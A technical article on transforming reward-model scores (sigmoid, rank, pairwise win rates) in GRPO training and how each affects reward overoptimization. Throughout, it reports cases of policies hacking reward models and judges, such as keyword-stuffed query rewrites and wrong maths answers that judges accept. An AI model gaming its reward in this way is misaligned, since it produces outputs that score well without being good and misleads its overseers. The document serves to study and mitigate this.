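# Rank, pairwise and sigmoid transforms of reward model scores in group-based reinforcement learning

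## Reward models, response groups and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of quality, for tasks where no program can check the answer. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of responses. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any new response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, enough of this training will produce responses that score well without being good. Some remedies leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before the training algorithm uses them, by squeezing them into a fixed range, ranking them, or replacing them with comparisons between pairs of responses.

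### Scores from comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y), and the probability that y beats a rival y′ written for the same prompt is

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means y wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%.

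*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how to fit a reward model by maximum likelihood. Each training example pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, and its loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the average loss stops falling.

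Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a constant c added to every score for a prompt cancels: (r(y) + c) − (r(y′) + c) = r(y) − r(y′). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models across prompts, proves that such shifts leave the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and a score of 3 for a poem against 1 for a piece of code does not show that the poem is better. (Absolute ratings do fix the level, so this does not apply to reward models trained by regression on them.) The size of a gap is meaningful, because doubling every score would change the predicted odds. Small gaps are still suspect, because *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses.

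### The GRPO loop

The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. Each response gets a signed weight called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, while the size of the advantage affects how far the probability shifts.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its advantages by comparing responses with one another. One round goes like this.

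1. The current policy writes several responses to one prompt, the response group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; many later experiments use 8 or fewer.
2. The reward model scores each response, which yields r₁ to r_G for a group of size G.
3. Group standardization turns scores into advantages: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. An update raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

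A group of four responses with scores 1, 2, 2 and 5 has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Adding 100 to every score does not change the advantages, so the constant that Bradley–Terry fitting leaves undetermined has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* notes that scoring relative to a group suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons.

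Standardization also discards the spread of the scores. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.04 give the same four advantages as before, so if those small differences are noise, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation for this kind of reason. But Lambert notes that when only one or two answers in a group are right, the division amplifies a signal that may be worth having.

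*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that advantages within a group always sum to zero, so one response's advantage can rise only if another's falls. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so padding in a high-scoring answer gets as much credit as the step that made it correct.

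The drift penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is estimated by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between each response's log-probability under the policy and under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely produce. GRPO subtracts a multiple of it from the objective, and *DeepSeekMath* used a multiplier of 0.04. The penalty is optional, and Lambert observes that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit it.

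Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains an extra model, called the value model or critic, to predict the return (the reward still to come) at each token. It then computes advantages from the difference between actual and predicted returns. Very large rewards make returns harder for the critic to predict, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that this explains much of the benefit of bounded rewards under PPO. GRPO has no critic, so it may not share that benefit.

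### Exploitation and overoptimization

The reward model's untransformed score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality of a response. Researchers can estimate true quality using human raters, an independent judge or a known correct answer. Exploitation, usually called reward hacking in the literature, means raising the proxy reward through the reward model's errors instead of through better responses.

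*CoRe* (2026) describes a clear case of overoptimization through keyword stuffing. Its language model rewrites people's video searches, and a relevance model supplies the reward. The relevance model was mildly biased toward overlapping keywords. During a pilot, the policy began adding hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant, which raised the scores of videos that users had clicked but barely changed the scores of the rest. The reward also covered each rewrite only up to a length cap, so rambling past the cap was not penalized, and the reward metrics did not show that anything was wrong.

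Exploiting a reward model can also harm abilities other than the one it is meant to score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that exploitation of a learned reward model for helpfulness reduced performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a formal definition of hackability from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Let J(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and J*(π) its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies exist with J(π) < J(π′) but J*(π) > J*(π′), so that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The definition requires only that such a move exists, not that training will make it. A transform might influence whether training does.

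Overoptimization is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it systematically. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher scores no longer reflect better quality. Plotting the reward on held-out prompts therefore does not reveal overoptimization.

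Exploitation can begin without an initial rise in quality, although the usual picture is that quality rises first and falls later. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The reward came from a frozen language model, the judge, which received the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, none gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on held-out problems. When the smaller policy was trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its held-out answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted one solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

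The judges had this weakness before training began. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers, they also passed between 16% and 56% of wrong ones, depending on the pairing, and training steered the policy toward wrong answers of that kind. In Wang's control runs, which rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained about five points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain. The smaller policy's failure to improve under a judge is therefore weak evidence about the judge. Its drop in accuracy is stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed roughly level in the control runs.

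### What a flat reward curve can mean

The transforms come in three families. Sigmoid transforms squeeze each score into a fixed range, so extremely high scores add little extra reward. They often first subtract the score of a reference response generated by the model before this training. Rank transforms keep each response's position within its group but discard the size of the gaps between scores. Pairwise methods use a judge to compare responses two at a time, then reward each response according to its within-group win rate, the share of its group that it beats.

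All three transforms change the reward that the trainer sees, and trainers rely on that reward because every run already produces it. Fu and colleagues recommend relying on it. In their experiments with PAR (Preference As Reward), a sigmoid transform, the policy still won most comparisons with the starting model around the point where the reward levelled off, and they propose using the plateau as a signal to stop training.

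A plateau in the reward curve may mean that exploitation has stopped. It may also mean that learning has slowed and the policy has stayed nearer its starting point, where it has had less chance both to exploit the reward model and to improve. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would have achieved that without any transform. A third possibility is that the plotted quantity cannot rise. A reward capped at one flattens near one even if the raw score keeps climbing. Within-group win rates average one half in every group, because each comparison has one winner and one loser, so a curve of that average would be flat throughout training.

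Three tests help to tell these possibilities apart.

True quality needs to be checked well after the reward levels off, since a good result at the best checkpoint can hide a later collapse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge's verdict alone set the reward, reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but accuracy then held up through many further steps. Kenton and colleagues regard this stability as the more useful result. On tasks without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

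Slow learning could explain some of the delay before any decline in the runs with a critic. These runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. However, slow learning alone would not explain their higher peak.

Comparing true quality at equal proxy reward or equal KL divergence from the initial policy controls for training speed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. If a transform merely slows training, its policy should be no better than an untransformed one at the same KL divergence. Higher true quality at the same divergence means the transform has changed what the policy learned. Matching on proxy reward works similarly, provided that both runs are compared on the raw score, because transformed rewards are on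 different scales.

In an example from Wang, a larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge took 2.6 times as many training steps to reach a set level of exploitation as a small policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge. The larger policy also reached that level at 2.3 times the KL divergence, 13.5–15.8 nats (the natural-log unit) against 5.0–7.3, so the difference was not only in how fast the policies moved from their starting points. Comparing policies at equal KL also has a weakness, because two policies can be equally far from the start but have moved in different directions.

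Accuracy on a fixed benchmark does not show whether the judge can still tell good from bad among the trained policy's outputs, because the policy drifts toward responses that the benchmark never contained. Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. They define reward hacking as a decline in this coefficient over training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to a judge that outputs probabilities. It uses an answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run to measure calibration error, the typical gap between stated probability and frequency of being right. The error was 0.074 for this judge and 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy.

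Results on this test can decline even when training is going well. As a policy improves, its crude mistakes disappear first, and the subtle ones that remain are harder for any judge to spot. The test should therefore be read alongside a measure of true quality, since a decline is less worrying when accuracy is rising than when it is falling. Applying a sigmoid or a ranking to the scores also doesn't change a frozen reward model, so if the model separates good responses from bad ones more reliably at the end of a run with transformed scores, the cause must be the responses that the policy has learned to write.

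## How each transform changes the training signal

In GRPO, scores affect the policy only through the advantages, so a transform matters only to the extent that it changes the advantages. For example, a group of five responses might have scores of 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0. One response is far ahead, one is clearly behind, and the other three are nearly tied.

The mean score is 0.4. The population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G, is 1.36, and the sample version, which divides by G − 1, is 1.52. Both versions are in use. With the sample version, PyTorch's default, the untransformed scores give advantages of 1.71, −0.20, −0.26, −0.33 and −0.92. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that inspect very large images, notes that switching from the population to the sample version multiplies every advantage by √((G − 1)/G). For five responses this factor is 0.89,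 which acts like a slightly lower learning rate. The worked figures below use the sample version unless otherwise noted.

### Rescaling and clipping

Min-max scaling maps scores onto the range from 0 to 1:

reward = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

Fu and colleagues take the minimum and maximum from a running record of training. They also try subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Within one group, both methods amount to a·r + b with a positive a, and *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, has a short proof that GRPO cancels any such change. The group mean μ becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so

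(a·r + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ.

Under GRPO, then, min-max scaling does nothing at all, whatever it does under PPO.

An exception occurs when the trainer adds the score to other rewards before standardizing. If response A earns 3 and 0 on two rewards and response B earns 1 and 1, A leads by 3 to 2. Dividing the first reward by 4 puts B ahead by 1.25 to 0.75. *MO-GRPO* proves that rescaling can reverse the order like this.

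Clipping replaces scores above a ceiling with the ceiling and scores below a floor with the floor. Fu and colleagues set these limits one running standard deviation above and below the running mean. If the limits are −1 and 1, the 3.0 in the example becomes 1, and the advantages become 1.41, 0.14, 0.00, −0.14 and −1.41. The response that scored 0.1 is now mildly encouraged instead of mildly discouraged. All scores above the ceiling become equal, so if every score in a group is above it, the advantages are all zero and the group provides no training signal.

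### Sigmoid transforms

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the log-sigmoid of the centred score:

reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They derive it in four steps.

1. Call a response good if it would beat the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is sigmoid(r − r_ref).
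2. Aim for a policy that reweights the starting model's responses by their probability of being good, raised to the power 1/γ.
3. Maximizing the average reward u minus γ times the KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(u/γ).
4. The policies in steps 2 and 3 match if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good.

The sigmoid transform needs a reference score because comparison data don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. With a sigmoid, unlike a linear function, the gaps between transformed scores depend on that level. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt removes this dependence.

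The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − sigmoid(r − r_ref). It is close to 1 well below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.007 five points above it. Suppose two responses have 99% and 99.9% chances of beating the reference. With γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, although a learned reward model probably cannot distinguish them reliably. The log-sigmoid multiplies those odds by only 1.01. Returns diminish past the reference, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues want it to be good but achievable. By default, they use the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, they use the score of a canned refusal.

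The logarithm also makes it sensible to add several rewards, since adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. For example, one response might have a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their summed raw scores are equal, but the summed log-sigmoids are higher for the balanced response because its product of probabilities is 1.8 times as large.

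This derivation assumes that the reward enters the objective unchanged. GRPO divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, so its best policy is not the one in step 3, and the contrast between 10 and 1.01 does not apply to GRPO.

PAR drops the logarithm. With one reference or with M of them, it is

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref), or the average of sigmoid(r − r_ref,m) over the M references.

The sigmoid of the difference between a response's score and a reference's score is the reward model's probability that the response beats the reference. It stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid falls without limit for bad responses. Its slope peaks at 0.25 when the two scores are equal. Training begins near this point because the reference responses come from the starting model. Using several references with different scores makes the curve gentler. With references at −1 and 1, for example,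 the slope halfway between them is 0.20. Fu and colleagues use ten references by default.

With a reference score of 0, the sigmoid maps the five scores to 0.953, 0.525, 0.500, 0.475 and 0.269. Standardizing these values gives advantages of 1.63, −0.08, −0.18, −0.28 and −1.10. These are fairly close to the untransformed advantages, because the sigmoid is nearly straight between −1 and 1 and only the score of 3.0 falls where it curves.

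### Ranks and win rates

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GOPO*, skips standardization and sets the advantage directly from the rank:

advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) · 4/(G − 1).

The best response has rank 1 and gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. The example group gets 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. Choi and colleagues calculate that their mean square is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 at G = 8, while population standardization always gives 1. If the gradient noise is uncorrelated across responses and equal in size, the noise's contribution to the squared length of the update grows by the same factor. GOPO therefore takes steps about 1.3 times as long at G = 8, so comparing it with GRPO at the same learning rate can confuse the effect of longer steps with the effect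 of ranking.

When the comparisons come from scalar scores without ties, a response beats exactly those ranked below it, so its within-group win rate is w = (G − rank)/(G − 1). Putting that into the GOPO formula gives

advantage = 4(w − ½).

Win rates computed from scores are therefore rescaled ranks. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of the group that scores no higher than the response, counting the response itself, and subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The example group gets 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, a fifth of the GOPO values. The paper also proves that, as the number of samples grows, this share converges to the response's quantile among everything the policy might write for that prompt.

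The methods handle tied scores differently. GOPO's formula assumes a strict order, so two responses with identical scores still end up a full step apart. Zhu and colleagues count a tie as a win for both. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), which studies judges that compare generated images, counts a tie as half a win for each.

Win rates are no longer equivalent to ranks when a pairwise judge makes the comparisons. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator on standardized win rates from such a judge. Unlike comparisons of scalar scores, the judge's verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three then have a win rate of one half, and the policy learns nothing from them. A judge also needs 28 comparisons for a group of eight, while a reward model needs only eight scores.

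Win rates make each response's reward depend on the rest of its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean in a group of G responses amplifies the win-rate signal by G/(G − 1), or 1.14 for eight responses, because each win raises one response's reward and lowers another's. They also note that with two responses, standardization keeps only the sign of the score difference. Raw scores, PAR and win rates therefore give identical advantages in groups of two.

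There is also a soft win rate, the average of sigmoid(r_i − r_j) over the other group members j. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* logs it as a diagnostic but does not train on it. It is PAR with the other group members as references, and it lies between scores and ranks in the following sense. If the gaps between scores are large, each sigmoid is close to 0 or 1 and the average approaches the ordinary win rate. If the gaps are small, sigmoid(z) is close to ½ + z/4, and the average becomes

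½ + (G/(G − 1)) · (r_i − group mean)/4,

a straight-line function of the score, which standardization turns back into the ordinary GRPO advantages.

Adding a response that loses to all the others gives each of them exactly one more win under hard win rates, so the differences between their win counts stay the same. Under soft win rates, some gain more than others, so the differences change.

The table sets the advantages side by side, with a reference score of 0 for the log-sigmoid and PAR.

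| Transform | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or min-max | 1.71 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.92 |
| Clipping to −1 and 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −1.41 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.43 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −1.39 |
| PAR | 1.63 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.28 | −1.10 |
| Soft win rate | 1.66 | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −1.06 |
| Win rate, standardized | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
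| GOPO (not standardized) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

In every row, the response with a score of 3.0 gets the largest advantage, so training reinforces it under all of these transforms, even if it earned that score by exploiting the reward model. The advantages of the other responses vary more between rows. For example, the second-best response gets a negative advantage with raw scores but a large positive one with ranks.

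### Outliers

GRPO already limits the advantage a response can get from one extremely high score, even without bounded rewards. A common argument for bounding rewards is that such a score could dominate an update. When GRPO divides by the population standard deviation, the advantages in a group sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one response has advantage A, the others sum to −A, and their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1). So A² + A²/(G − 1) cannot exceed G, and A cannot exceed √(G − 1). This limit is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.94 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is (G − 1)/√G, or 1.79 for a group of five, and the 3.0 in the example already gets 1.71.

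Ranks set a tighter limit, and the difference is considerable for large groups. GOPO's values never go above 2, and ranks without ties, standardized with the population standard deviation, stay below √3 (about 1.73) at any group size.

An outlier mostly distorts the advantages of the other responses. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one score grows, the advantages of all the others converge on −1/√(G − 1), so the differences between them vanish. If the 3.0 in the example becomes 30, that response's advantage rises only from 1.71 to 1.79. But the difference in advantage between the responses that scored 0.1 and −1.0 falls from 0.72 to 0.08, so the policy learns almost nothing about which is better. Under PAR, the same change reduces that difference only from 1.02 to 0.95, and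 under GOPO it stays at 3.

Under GRPO, a sigmoid helps with outliers by preserving the contrast among the other responses in the group. A response that scores 30 by exploiting the reward model still gets the largest advantage.

Li, Tian and colleagues also prove that replacing the mean with a median is not enough, because the outlier is still far from the median. Dividing by a scale that ignores the outlier lets its advantage grow without limit, and dividing by a scale that includes it squeezes the other responses' advantages together, as before. They instead pass each deviation u from a robust centre through u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), which leaves small deviations almost unchanged and levels off at ±κ. This curve is S-shaped like PAR's, but its centre comes from the group rather than from a reference response.

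### Saturation

The sigmoid flattens at high scores, which is supposed to leave the policy little to gain from pushing them higher. If four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference, PAR gives them rewards of 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, all within 0.007 of each other. Standardizing these rewards gives advantages of −1.42, 0.05, 0.59 and 0.79, compared with −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 for the raw scores. PAR changes the spacing of the advantages, but the update is as large as it would be with the raw scores and still moves the policy toward the highest score.

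Once scores are far above the reference, raising them all by the same amount barely changes the advantages. In this region, sigmoid(z) is very nearly 1 − e^(−z). Subtracting the group mean removes the 1. Raising every score by c multiplies each e^(−z) by e^(−c), and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 therefore produce the same four advantages to two decimals. The log-sigmoid approaches −e^(−z) in this region, so it produces them as well.

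The saturation's remaining effect is to reinforce the top response about a third less than raw scores would and to penalize the bottom one more. That could slow exploitation a little if the exploit is usually the top response. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, along with its lack of a critic, may help to explain why Fu and colleagues found PAR less useful under GRPO than under PPO.

The signal does fade when the standard deviation is small enough to be comparable to the constant that most implementations add to it to avoid dividing by zero. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* uses a constant of 0.0001. For the scores 5 to 8 points above the reference, this reduces the advantages by only 3%. For four scores one point apart that begin 8.4 points above the reference, the standard deviation is about the same size as the constant, so the advantages halve. If the scores begin 13 points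 above it, about 1% of the signal remains. The constant therefore determines how far above the reference scores must be before saturation weakens the signal.

Rounding has a more abrupt effect. The sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 at about 17 points above the reference in 32-bit arithmetic, and at about 6.2 points in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. Responses beyond that point tie, and if every response in a group ties, all their advantages are zero. The log-sigmoid largely avoids this because its values approach 0, where floating-point numbers are much closer together.

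The third case, used in Dr. GRPO, is to skip the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three algorithms on rewards of 0 and 1 and attributes the change in training objective to how they treat the standard deviation, not to the choice of baseline. Under PAR, Dr. GRPO would give advantages between −0.004 and 0.002 in the saturated group and between −0.28 and 0.41 in the five-score group. Prompts on which the policy already scores far above the reference would therefore contribute almost nothing to training, which is the intended effect of the sigmoid's flat end.

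A single scale for the whole batch, as in *ViRA*, has a similar effect as long as other prompts in the batch are not saturated. If every prompt is saturated, dividing by the batch scale magnifies the remaining differences again. Adam causes similar magnification even when the advantage is not divided by anything, because it divides each step by a running measure of gradient size.

### Small gaps

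*Pref-GRPO* blames reward hacking in image generation on "illusory advantage", in which standardization magnifies trivial score differences. A response's advantage is Δr_i/σ, where Δr_i is its score minus the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation. This puts a factor of 1/σ in front of the gradient, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the gradient's length is proportional to 1/σ. They argue that when a reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, σ is tiny, so the update is disproportionately large and the policy fits noise and small biases in the reward model.

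The proportionality holds only if Δr_i stays fixed while σ shrinks, which is impossible because halving every gap in a group also halves σ. A group with trivial gaps therefore gets an update of the usual size rather than a larger one. This is still a problem, because the update should be much smaller.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items, and the reward for a recommendation is the share of human responders who named the item. Suppose 40 people responded and only one list in the group scores a hit. After division by the group's standard deviation, a hit on an item that one person named earns the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. Rewards of 0 and 1 do not have this problem. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, their standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5 (population version), so the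 division changes little. One run with fractional rewards diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another, on a different model and with a control on length, trained normally, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

*Pref-GRPO* proposes win rates as the solution, on the grounds that they spread out between 0 and 1 and so have a larger variance than tightly clustered scores. Eight responses in strict order do have win rates with a population standard deviation of 0.33, but this is true whether the gaps between their underlying scores are 10 points or a thousandth of a point. Multiplying the five example scores by 0.001 leaves GOPO's values at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and GRPO's advantages don't change either. GRPO magnifies small gaps when it divides by the standard deviation, while ranking does so earlier, when a comparison turns a tiny gap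 into a full step. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies small differences, and they consider this a benefit where the order is reliable. That benefit doesn't extend to responses of equal quality, because they have no correct order.

In a group that mixes large and small gaps, ranks make the problem worse. The responses that scored 0.1 and −0.1 in the example differ in advantage by 0.13 under GRPO and by 1.26 under standardized win rates. Suppose the reward model slightly prefers longer answers and three responses are otherwise equal. Ranks put the longest a full step above the next, even when another response in the group scores so much higher that the length preference would have almost no effect under raw scores.

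*Pref-GRPO* nevertheless reports better training with win rates, even when it computes them from the same reward model's scores. This could be because outlier scores affect win rates less. The larger variance of win rates cannot explain the improvement, since *Pref-GRPO* standardizes them afterwards.

A separate pairwise judge could do better if it recognized equal responses as equal, but a judge that must pick a winner cannot report a tie. If it picks at random among eight equal responses, the population standard deviation of their win rates is typically 0.19, and standardizing turns these random differences into full-sized advantages. Random verdicts average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias towards length or a particular style does not.

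Allowing ties only partly helps. If all 28 comparisons in a group of eight are ties, every advantage is correctly zero. If just one is not a tie, its winner and loser get population-standardized advantages of 2 and −2, and the other six responses get 0. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the winner and loser 0.07 and −0.07.

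## What can be proved about transforms and exploitation

The log-sigmoid, PAR and ranks all give a higher reward to a higher score. The response with the highest score for a prompt therefore still gets the highest reward after the transform, even if its high score is an error. A policy that always writes this response gets the highest average reward available, with or without a transform, and no other response beats it in a comparison of scores. With unlimited training and no penalty for drift, the optimal policy would be the same with any of these transforms or none.

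Clipping and the use of a separate pairwise judge are exceptions. Clipping makes all scores above the ceiling equal, so the response that originally scored highest may tie with better ones. A separate pairwise judge can change the order of the responses, for better or worse, and if its verdicts form a cycle, there may be no top response.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It uses only the order of the scores, so applying any increasing transform to them leaves the selected response unchanged. Best-of-n is therefore a good test of how much exploitation is possible when the gaps between scores have no influence.

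If a proxy reward ranks responses correctly, sampling more responses in best-of-n cannot systematically lower the expected true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays correct even though the scores are wrong.

A small error at the top of the reward model's ranking can make selection from more samples give worse results. Suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are exploits with zero quality. The highest-ranked of n samples then has an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1). This is 0.45 for a single sample, peaks at 0.62 for four samples and falls to 0.04 for 64.

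*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the same rise and fall with trained reward models. Human labels are expensive, so the OpenAI researchers replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, used the proxies to select responses, and scored those responses with the gold model.

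Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it at up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held.

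Larger proxies and more comparison data improved the gold scores. Those changes can correct the ranking, which an increasing transform cannot do. Adding a KL penalty to PPO runs raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, and its effect on the gold score resembled that of early stopping. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with a different gold model and proxies of 44 million parameters. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and converted the proxy scores to percentiles, which is a rank transform. In some runs the gold score still rose and then fell as n increased. In others the proxy scores matched the gold scores so poorly that not selecting at all was best.

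They also prove that, under their assumptions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In their abstract they call the rise and fall "inevitable", but the theorem allows all four shapes, and the ranking errors determine which one occurs.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a further replication with much larger models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and n went up to 8,192. The paper focuses on the height of the peak, which grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance between reward models, although a plain logarithm explained 99.0%.

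Their theory sets a ceiling on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, D is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that true quality is normally distributed and independent across responses. Under these assumptions, the ceiling applies to any method that chooses responses using the M comparisons, including methods that use transformed scores, because those scores contain no information beyond the comparisons.

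The same paper gives some support for win rates. Aouad and colleagues score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and use this to show that a method can come close to the ceiling when labels are noisy. As the number of compared responses grows, the expected shortfall from choosing the top scorer instead of the truly best response shrinks to zero. But for eight responses, with label noise on the same scale as the spread of true quality, the proof only guarantees a shortfall below about 2,000 standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful. The proof also assumes that the judge's errors are random, so it doesn't cover a steady preference for longer answers, which would not average out.

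### When the gaps between scores matter

The order of the scores determines which single response is best, but not which of two approaches is better when each produces a range of scores. The choice of transform can therefore change which approach scores better, and two examples show this happening in opposite directions.

In the first example, the policy can attempt an exploit that scores 20 in 10% of samples and 0 otherwise, or write honest responses that always score 1. In the second, an exploit always scores 0.05, and a real improvement scores 2 in 40% of samples and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid column uses a reference score of 0, and the last column compares the two approaches within each example.

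| Approach | Mean score | Mean sigmoid | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit: 20 in 10% of samples | 2.00 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Steady honest response: 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Steady exploit: 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 60% |
| Real gain: 2 in 40% of samples | 0.80 | 0.65 | 40% |

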